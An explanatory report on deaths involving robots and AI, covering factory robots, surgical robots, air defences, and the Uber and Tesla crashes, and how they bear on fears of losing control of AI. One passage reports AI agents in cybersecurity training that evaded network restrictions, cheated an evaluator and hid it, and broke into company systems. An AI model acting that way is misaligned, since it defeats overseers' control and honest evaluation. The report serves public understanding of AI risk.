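# Deaths Linked to AI and Robots, and Whether They Point Toward Catastrophe

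## What it means for a machine to be involved in a killing

Robots and artificial intelligence (AI) have played a part in deaths in factories, on roads, in wars and after private conversations with AI. In the oldest kind of case, a worker steps within reach of a robot arm that cannot sense him, and the arm continues its programmed movement and crushes him. In one of the newest, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and Ukrainian investigators believe its onboard software picked the final target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting.

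The arm and the drone have only a little in common. In each case, a machine did something that no person was choosing at that moment, and somebody died as a result. People had already built the machine, programmed it, put it in place and switched it on, but they had decided very different amounts in advance. Whoever installed the arm had fixed its path, while whoever launched the drone had set where it should fly and, if the investigators are right, left the software to choose what to hit there.

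Some people read deaths linked to AI and robots as early signs that humanity will lose control of AI on a catastrophic scale. Others see them as factory accidents, road accidents and acts of war that happen to involve newer equipment. The two camps often use the same words for different things, so this report defines its terms first.

### Five ways into the chain of causes

An AI-linked death is one that an AI system helped cause, whether by striking, steering, selecting, recommending or persuading. Saying that a machine "decides" something along the way means only that its computation, rather than a person's choice, determines it.

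A robot can strike someone with its moving parts. In the simplest installations, the machine decides almost nothing, because a program fixes its path and a timer or a signal from the production line starts the movement. People decide the path and speed, whether a fence surrounds the arm, whether opening the gate cuts the power, and whether to enter the arm's work area while it is powered.

Software does more when it steers a vehicle. It has to work out from cameras and other sensors what is on the road, predict where those things will go, and keep adjusting speed and direction. Its developers decide what it must recognise and where it may operate. Crashes that look identical can differ in how the work was divided between people and software. In a car with driver assistance, the person at the wheel is still the driver and has to watch the road, while in a driverless taxi nobody on board has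 that job.

Some weapons can select their own targets. The software compares what the weapon's sensors pick up with a stored description of a target, such as a tank or a fuel container, and attacks when the two match. People decide what goes into the description and where and when to send the weapon. Many other drones use image recognition only in the last seconds of flight, to stay locked on a target that an operator has already chosen. This guidance is easy to mistake for target selection. Meduza reports that until 2026 it was the only use of machine vision at scale in the war in Ukraine. A loitering munition, a drone that flies over an area looking for a target and destroys itself in hitting it, may select the target itself or only track one that an operator has chosen.

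Software can also recommend a target and leave the attack to people. A targeting support system gathers intelligence and proposes or ranks targets, which affects which people or buildings an officer considers and in what order. The officer then decides whether to attack. That is formally the larger decision, but how much it matters depends on how much time the officer has and how much of the underlying intelligence he can see. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias, and an approval that takes a few seconds may add very little scrutiny.

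In the last route, a person talks with a chatbot and then kills himself or someone else. The software determines each reply, while its developers decide how to train it, which replies to block and whether a long conversation about death should set off an alarm. Because a person commits the fatal act, cause is harder to establish here than for any other route on the list. A person in despair usually has other reasons for it, and nobody can test what would have happened without the chatbot.

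One death can fit several of these descriptions. For example, a drone that selects a target also steers itself there and strikes. The most useful label describes the largest decision that people left to the machine.

### Robots, AI systems and autonomous weapons

A robot is a machine that carries out physical movements under the control of a program, which need not involve AI. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, gives a workable definition of an AI model as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that influence physical or virtual surroundings. An arm that repeats a fixed path infers nothing, so it is a robot without AI. A chatbot is AI without a robot, and a drone that recognises fuel tanks is both. Many factory deaths are therefore not strictly AI-linked, but they belong in this history because they are the longest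 record of what happens when people share a space with machines that move by themselves.

An autonomous weapon, as defined in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition, and that the American one depends on the human operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology. A decades-old air defence battery that fires by itself at anything matching a radar profile can therefore qualify, while the most advanced AI does not if an officer has to approve each target it proposes.

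Human involvement comes in three grades:

- **Approval of each action.** Nothing happens until a person allows that particular attack or movement. Military writers call this "human in the loop".
- **Supervision with power to stop.** The machine goes ahead unless someone intervenes ("human on the loop").
- **Absence after launch.** Once the machine is on its way nobody approves and nobody can call it back ("human out of the loop").

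In practice, people use these terms less consistently than the list suggests. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first two grades to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons, and criticizes the interchangeable use of related phrases such as "meaningful human control". A weapon called "autonomous" may still have had a person watching it. The Pentagon's definition expressly includes supervised weapons that an operator can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported when the current text took effect. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to that text within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which argues that the revision will matter only if it changes the definition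 itself.

The same grades apply to civilian machines. A driver monitoring a car with driver assistance, for example, is a supervisor with the power to stop it. In every setting, though, the grade describes only the formal arrangement, and a supervisor who has two seconds to notice a mistake may not be able to intervene in time.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that commanders are always responsible for the weapons they employ, including those that operate without supervision. Nasu pointed out that many existing munitions already have no human in charge at the point of impact. On this view, the questions worth asking concern the launch: whether the weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, and whether the commander had limited where it could go.

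### Malfunction, misuse and misalignment

A malfunction is a system failing to do what its designers and operators intended. A faulty sensor reports that a robot's cage is empty, and the arm starts up with a technician inside. (The arm that crushes a worker while moving exactly as programmed is a borderline case. The arm worked. The installation around it, which should have kept people out or stopped the arm, did not.)

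Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a working system to do harm, for instance by asking a chatbot how to make a poison and then making it. Much killing in war is closest to this category, because a drone that hits its operators' intended target has not malfunctioned, although the army concerned would not call it misuse.

Misalignment is a separate case, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and operators did not want it to have. The best-documented example so far involved no deaths. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a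 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. OpenAI at first treated these events mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it now attributes them to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects that talk of rogue agents draws investigators' attention to the model's behaviour and away from the managers who designed the environment it ran in, which helps the company defend itself. This concern is fair, and it applies to deaths as much as to break-ins. But the label can still be accurate, because a model can pursue an aim nobody wanted as a result of managers' carelessness. A report can include both facts.

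The category a death falls into affects what anyone can infer from it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers distinguish misuse and misalignment from "mistakes", which correspond roughly to malfunctions. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce mistakes drastically, and they think mistakes are significantly less likely than the other two to cause severe harm. If they are right, a death caused by a malfunctioning robot is weak evidence about the disasters they fear most. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, however, argue that even if someone solved misalignment completely, a malfunction in a powerful enough system could still cause a loss of control.

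### Loss of control, and why a death toll does not settle it

Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. The difficulty of regaining control is the more important part of the definition. Stix and colleagues compared existing definitions and found that the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed survey of the science by a large group of experts, uses the term when there is no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible.

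Other definitions of loss of control are wider. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, applies the term to any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A drone without a radio link arguably meets that definition while it is in flight. It does not meet the narrower one, because the army that launched it chose to cut the link and can decline to launch another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, uses a still wider definition. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and insist that it is always relative to who is in control and at what level. By that standard, a worker pinned by a robot has lost control completely, while the factory's managers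 have lost hardly any. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time. Their definition is coherent, but the narrow one is better for deciding whether anything new and catastrophic is on the way, because theirs cannot help with that question.

Stix and colleagues grade the events in between by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A single death would rank as a deviation if people could switch the machine off afterwards.

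SB 53 shows how legislators handled the same problem. The law is best known for a number, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, but the number is only one of several conditions. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful kind of model, a "frontier model", will materially contribute to that many deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

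- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which almost certainly excludes the image recognition on a cheap drone or the software in a factory arm. Lawful activity of the federal government is exempt. A hundred suicides linked to one chatbot over a year would not count as a single incident. An air strike that killed a hundred people on a computer's recommendation would fall outside the second item if the officer who approved it had exercised meaningful oversight, though lawyers could dispute at length whether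 the oversight was meaningful.

The law also covers some failures of control that kill no one. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, even if no one is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's list of definitions does not include "loss of control".

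### How strong the evidence is

Claims about machines that kill travel fast, and the support behind them ranges from accident reports to a remark by one person. From strongest to weakest, it comes in five grades:

1. **A published official investigation.** Investigators with access to the machine, the site and the witnesses set out their reasoning where others can check it.
2. **Forensic findings reported by the press.** Specialists have examined the wreckage or the code, but readers get their conclusions second-hand. In the Zaporizhzhia case the specialists also worked for one side in a war.
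3. **Leaked findings.** Unnamed people describe an inquiry that is unfinished or secret. They may be accurate and still have passed on only the part that suits them.
4. **Allegations in a lawsuit.** One party's lawyers choose what goes in, and no court has yet tested it. Chat logs that a complaint reproduces can be much stronger than the conclusions the lawyers draw from them.
5. **A single interested witness.** One person who stands to gain from being believed gives an account that nobody else confirms.

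Each grade applies to a particular claim, not to a whole case. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported the possible use in Libya of autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, and many commentators debated whether an autonomous robot had killed a person for the first time. The panel's report was official and published, but, as the Lieber Institute article points out, the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone while operating without human supervision.

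## Deaths caused by factory robots, surgical robots and automated air defences

The best-documented deaths involve machines that follow fixed rules. For example, a factory robot swings its arm to the press when a casting is ready, and a radar computer labels a track a missile when it looks like one. A machine can follow its rules perfectly and still kill someone the rules did not account for. A radar computer that labels a returning jet as a missile may be applying its criteria correctly. Sometimes a part breaks, and the machine moves in a way its rules don't specify.

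### Robert Williams and Kenji Urada

Robert Williams, 25, worked at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. A division of Litton, an industrial manufacturer, had supplied the plant with an automated store, in which one-ton transfer vehicles fetched parts from racks several levels high. In January 1979 the store was malfunctioning. Williams went in to investigate, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987). *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) gives the more common version, that someone had asked him to fetch parts by hand. On the third level, a transfer vehicle that was still running struck him from behind and crushed him. The machine kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). The court dates the death to 26 January,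 while most other accounts give 25 January.

Williams's family blamed the robot's design, claiming that it had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A jury ordered Litton to pay $10 million. Litton settled for less without admitting fault, then tried to recover the money from Ford. It argued that Ford had skipped the training Litton provided and had let Williams into the store while the lockout was off. (A lockout keeps a machine's power off while anyone is inside.) Litton lost, finally in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), on a point of law about who can pass on the cost of a settlement. Neither appeal decided whether Ford had left the lockout off, so this remains Litton's allegation.

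On 4 July 1981, Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, went to repair a robot that had broken down. Unhooking the fence around it would have cut the power. Posch writes that Urada climbed over the fence instead, then accidentally started the robot while it was in manual mode. The arm pinned him against a neighbouring machine and killed him. His colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off, although opening the fence would have done it. The regional labour standards bureau concluded that the workers did not know the machines well enough and that the machines were not regulated enough. The plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around its other two.

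The bureau's findings became public only in December 1981, when the news agency UPI reported that Urada was the first human killed by a robot. *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws* (Zyga, 2009) still called him the first recorded victim, although Williams had died nearly two and a half years before him. Other newspapers made the accident sound like a revolt. *Beware of robots!*, an item from soon afterwards, relayed a report that a robot in a Japanese car factory had gone "beserk".

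American safety researchers overlooked Williams too. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, described a death in July 1984 as the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States. The definition of a robot they quoted, a "reprogrammable multi-functional manipulator", may explain the omission, because it fits an arm much better than a vehicle that runs along storage racks. Anyone who counts only arms as robots can therefore argue that Urada was the first person killed by one. But the Michigan judges called the machine that killed Williams robotic, and Layne, who works for the same federal institute as Sanderson and colleagues did, dates the first American robot death to 1979.

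### A pattern visible by 1984

The man who died in 1984 was a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience, and his colleagues thought him one of the best at working with the plant's robots. He had finished a week's training on them three weeks earlier. The robot took castings out of one machine, dipped them in a tank and fed them to a press, in a 27-step cycle of about a minute. He went past the safety rail carrying an air hose, probably to clean scrap metal off the floor, and the back end of the robot caught him from behind and pinned him against a steel post. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because its program was still directing it to complete the movement. A nearby worker heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The operator died five days later.

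The plant had installed the post to stop the arm if it moved erratically. Sanderson and colleagues found that the post had created the gap in which the man died, and that neither he nor the managers had seen the danger. They still suggested that the major factor may have been his own behaviour, since he had been warned in training and by co-workers to stay out. That seems a little hard on him, given that the safety rail had openings 32 and 19 inches wide and nothing on the robot could detect a person.

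Sanderson and colleagues compared this death with four in Japan, one of which closely matches Urada's. All five victims were experienced. Each had breached a safety measure when he went in to fix something, and the robot had struck him from behind and pushed him against other equipment. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledged that five cases is very few, but they thought the similarities might predict how future victims would die, and later deaths have generally fit the pattern.

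### Forty-one deaths in American workplaces

Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), counted robot-related deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 2017. He used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a government register compiled by cross-checking death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and official files. Normally, at least two documents must confirm that a death was work-related. The register had no code for robots, so Layne searched its short written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless", "laser guided" and "exoskeleton", then read each match to check that a robot had played a part.

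He found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about three every two years.

| Feature of the death | Number of the 41 |
|---|---|
| The robot was fixed in place | 34 |
| The robot struck the person while moving under its own power | 32 |
| The death happened in manufacturing | 32 |
| The description mentions maintenance | 24 |

When Layne could identify the type of maintenance, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The share of maintenance deaths may be higher than the table shows, because some descriptions in the register lack detail and its earlier years left less room for them. Most of the robots were traditional industrial machines, so these deaths provide little evidence about robots that use AI.

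The total is probably too low as well. Layne thinks his search missed cases described in other words, such as "manipulator". Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reported an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne found, over a shorter period. The count may depend heavily on how a robot is defined, and Layne says no unambiguous definition exists. Both totals are in the dozens over roughly a quarter of a century.

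### Restarting with someone inside

In one of the four Japanese deaths that Sanderson and colleagues described, a worker started a welding robot while an unsuspecting co-worker was still within its reach. More than 40 years later, a very similar accident in Goseong killed a contractor's employee in his forties at Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the South Korean food company Ottogi.

On 21 September 2026 the plant was testing a robotic system that loads export goods onto pallets. After a fault, staff stopped the equipment, dealt with the problem and told the workers to leave the area. One man was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. Whoever restarted the system did not notice him, and the machine crushed his upper body. He died on 25 September, after an operation on his spine. This preliminary account comes from Seol (2026), *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* ("Robot restarted with worker still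 inside; worker in his forties dies"), which draws on the police, the labour ministry and the company. The police were still investigating the company for possible negligence, and the ministry planned to investigate possible breaches of two safety laws.

A death in the United States in March 2018 shows why experienced people enter a robot's area. A 63-year-old employee had adjusted a sensor and asked the operator to restart three robots so he could check the repair. He watched two full cycles from a safe place. During the third, he stepped into one robot's area and the robot came down on his head, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which reproduces a federal accident report. He had to watch the robots run to check the repair, so they could not be locked out.

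### What fences and lockouts have achieved

After the 1984 death, the die-casting company replaced its rails with a fence that closed the gaps. Sanderson and colleagues recommended a fence all the way round a robot, with an interlocked gate that cuts the power when it opens, control panels outside the fence, and discipline for anyone who went in without powering the robot down. They also advised against safety posts. The main international standard, ISO 10218, now addresses the same issues. Its current version, from 2025, has one part for the robot itself and one for the complete installation.

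These measures have probably made each robot much less dangerous. Annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, according to figures Layne cites, yet American deaths stayed at seven to nine in every period of five or six years. If US installations grew at a similar rate, the risk per robot must have fallen a lot. But Layne did not calculate a rate, and part of the improvement may have come from improvements to the robots themselves rather than from better fences.

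Fences keep people away from robots in normal operation, but the remaining danger is mostly to technicians who have a good reason to be inside and who depend on everyone following the lockout procedure every time. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found the same in Japan, where accidents most often happened when people entered a robot's area for maintenance or inspection. They also found that Japan's industrial standards and its safety regulations required different technical protection. South Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. At Ottogi SF, telling people to leave was evidently not enough. A sensor that blocked a restart while anyone was inside might have saved the man, and so might a lock to which only he had the key.

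### Surgical robots and the 144 deaths

A surgical robot has to work next to a human body, so fencing it off can't protect the patient. It also does less by itself than a factory arm, because a surgeon at a console controls the instruments inside the patient.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) collected every report on surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received from 2000 to 2013. The 10,624 reports included 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. They cannot establish that robots killed 144 patients.

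The FDA's MAUDE database collects reports of events that someone suspects may have involved a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, and they and distributors filed about 98% of the reports. A report establishes that a patient died and that a robot was in use, but not that the patient would have lived without the robot, since people die in conventional surgery too. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that most death reports made before 2013 gave little or no information about what had happened. The people who filed them attributed about a third of the deaths to the inherent risks of the operation and 7% to mistakes by the surgical team.

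Only nine of the 144 deaths were in reports that described a technical problem. Two of those nine were in the category for instruments that moved or switched on or off without the surgeon's command, the closest thing in the data to a robot acting by itself. Nobody has shown that such a malfunction caused either death.

From 2007 to 2013, the database recorded 5.7 deaths per 100,000 robotic procedures in gynaecology, urology and general surgery, and 52.2 per 100,000 in heart, chest, head and neck surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the operations in the second group are harder and that the surgeons doing them had less practice with robots. The gap could also arise if the patients in that group were sicker.

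Surgical robots could have caused far fewer than 144 deaths, but the number could also be higher because the database misses events that nobody reports. Deaths and injuries per procedure stayed roughly level from 2007, so these figures don't show that newer versions of the technology made patients safer or less safe. Alemzadeh and colleagues wanted better training, systems that monitor the operation and warn the surgeon, and better accident investigation, which would at least establish some of the causes.

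### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three men. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at incoming missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computers classify them and show the crew the results as icons on a screen. The system also sends aircraft a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF).

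Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery had identified the plane as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified his plane as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody died.

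The crews had the formal power to hold fire, but little time or information on which to base the decision. A crew that believes an anti-radiation missile is heading for its own radar has seconds to act and may die if it waits. According to The Register (2004), the British Ministry of Defence described the troops as inexperienced, "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions" and without equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This training encouraged automation bias. Communications were also so poor that a battery could be "very much alone".

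The board explained that this arrangement suited Iraq badly because it was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which a person would react too slowly. Over 30 days in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a low error rate can be far too high. If, as a hypothetical example, the system mistook an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. Nearly a third of the targets that a trusting crew fired on would then be friendly aircraft.

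The ministry cited a "system error" linked to the failure of the Tornado's IFF, while an unofficial account mentioned in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* blamed the Patriot for misidentifying the plane. Both explanations can be true, because the system had to classify the jet wrongly and the check that should have caught the mistake had to fail too. The board described a complex chain of failures, which the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory treats as unavoidable in some systems. It said there was often too little data to determine exact causes, and its full report is classified. White's widow sued the missile's manufacturer, Raytheon, in 2007.

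The board recommended repairing IFF, setting safe corridors for returning aircraft, and changing the software, displays and training so that operators had more control over firing. It is hard to judge how well this has worked, because the Patriot's performance in one war is a poor guide to its performance in the next. Giving operators more control also has risks. The Patriots had apparently stopped all nine missiles in Iraq, but in a heavy attack, a crew that stops to check each target may let one through. More control also doesn't help much if the operator sees only the same wrong icon. Better IFF would have done more to protect Main, Williams and White. The Pentagon had seen IFF perform badly in many exercises before the war, and the board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

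### The Oerlikon gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured about 15 more during an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla. The gun was one of eight in a line, 20 metres apart, and it was the soldiers' first day using live ammunition. Technicians had just finished repairing the gun, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). When it fired, the mount swung 90 degrees to the left, so the barrels pointed along the line of guns.

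The gun was a twin-barrelled 35mm Oerlikon with computerised controls, and news reports worldwide told of a robot cannon running wild. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, reported that it sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) reported a theory that a software glitch was to blame. But the defence minister told parliament that the burst lasted only an eighth of a second, and according to a later account the gun fired eight shells in two seconds. If either is right, the burst was too short for anyone to stop.

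A military board of inquiry reported in January 2008 that the cause was mechanical. A connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The same part had failed in another country, and the minister said that the manufacturer had never told South Africa. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that the board and the police both ruled out software and negligence. On these findings, AI played no part in the Lohatla deaths, so they do not belong in a count of AI-linked deaths.

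It is less clear whether anyone was at fault. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, told Engelbrecht that he was sure of negligence. His information suggested that the gun's end-stops were missing. These devices prevent a gun from turning beyond a set arc and cut its power if it starts to. An opposition politician asked a similar question about the gun's fixed safety pins. The soldiers' union blamed age and poor maintenance, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007). The defence ministry had still not published the board's full report when the minister announced its conclusions, so outsiders could not check how the board had dealt with the end-stops.

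The army took the guns out of service. The board recommended inspecting and repairing all of them, training without live ammunition, redesigning the weapon and testing it again before the army accepted it back. Training without live ammunition would prevent a repeat only until the guns had to fire live rounds again. Young's end-stops are the more interesting remedy because they would hold the barrels within a safe arc during live fire, whatever had broken.

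## Deaths involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems

A fence can keep people away from a factory robot, and an end-stop can keep a gun pointed within a safe arc. Neither is possible on a public road, where someone may step in front of a car at any point, so the car's software or a person supervising it has to notice them in time.

### From sensors to brakes

A self-driving car's software works in four stages. It detects objects using cameras, radar (which measures distance with radio waves) and lidar (which does the same with laser light). It classifies each object, for example as a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. It predicts where the object will go from how such objects usually move and how this one has moved so far. Then it plans the car's own path and steers, accelerates or brakes to follow it. A mistake at one stage affects all the later ones, so a car can detect a person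 several seconds before reaching them and still not brake, because the software has predicted that the person will stay out of its way.

The industry ranks automation in levels. Driverless taxis are Level 4, meaning they need no human supervision under certain conditions. Most systems people can buy are Level 2, or driver assistance, which the driver must supervise. Drivers' attention flags because supervising a machine is monotonous, and many trust the technology too much, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

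Companies testing self-driving cars often combine the two arrangements. The software is supposed to do all the driving, but an employee sits behind the wheel in case it fails. A test car of this kind killed Elaine Herzberg.

### Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, well away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit her at 39 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recordings to reconstruct what the software had computed:

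| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
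| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

When the car first detected Herzberg, it had plenty of time to stop. At 44 mph, the hardest braking the software allowed would have stopped it in under three seconds. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object that was either stationary or travelling along a lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

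The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so, and it registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when that second began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent a collision, not merely to make one less severe. Hard braking would not have prevented this collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.

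When the software registered the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at the software's maximum force would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would probably still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Most of the chance to save her was lost in the previous four seconds, while the software repeatedly reclassified her.

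The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched these off whenever its own system was driving. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection that Uber had not fully replaced.

That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterwards. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

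The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs. The report's details support a harsher view of Uber than that order implies. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the cameras it had installed to watch them. The NTSB called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber should have expected operators to miss things.

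Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. It also left Volvo's safety systems on and put a second operator back in the car. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the fatal weakness was a fairly ordinary engineering fault that engineers could fix once they knew about it.

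### Naibel Benavides Leon and the Tesla verdict

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the person supervising it is a customer rather than a trained employee. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

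In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

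Tesla argued that it should not be held responsible for what a distracted driver did. Its case was reasonable because McGee knew he was supposed to be watching the road, and he was pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed. The jury nevertheless decided that the way Tesla had designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. A driver can be mainly to blame for looking away while the manufacturer is partly to blame for making that feel safe.

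The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Three times Tesla's compensatory payments would be about $128 million. Business groups also filed a brief supporting Tesla, objecting to a legal duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated 9 July.

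### Deaths reported to the federal government

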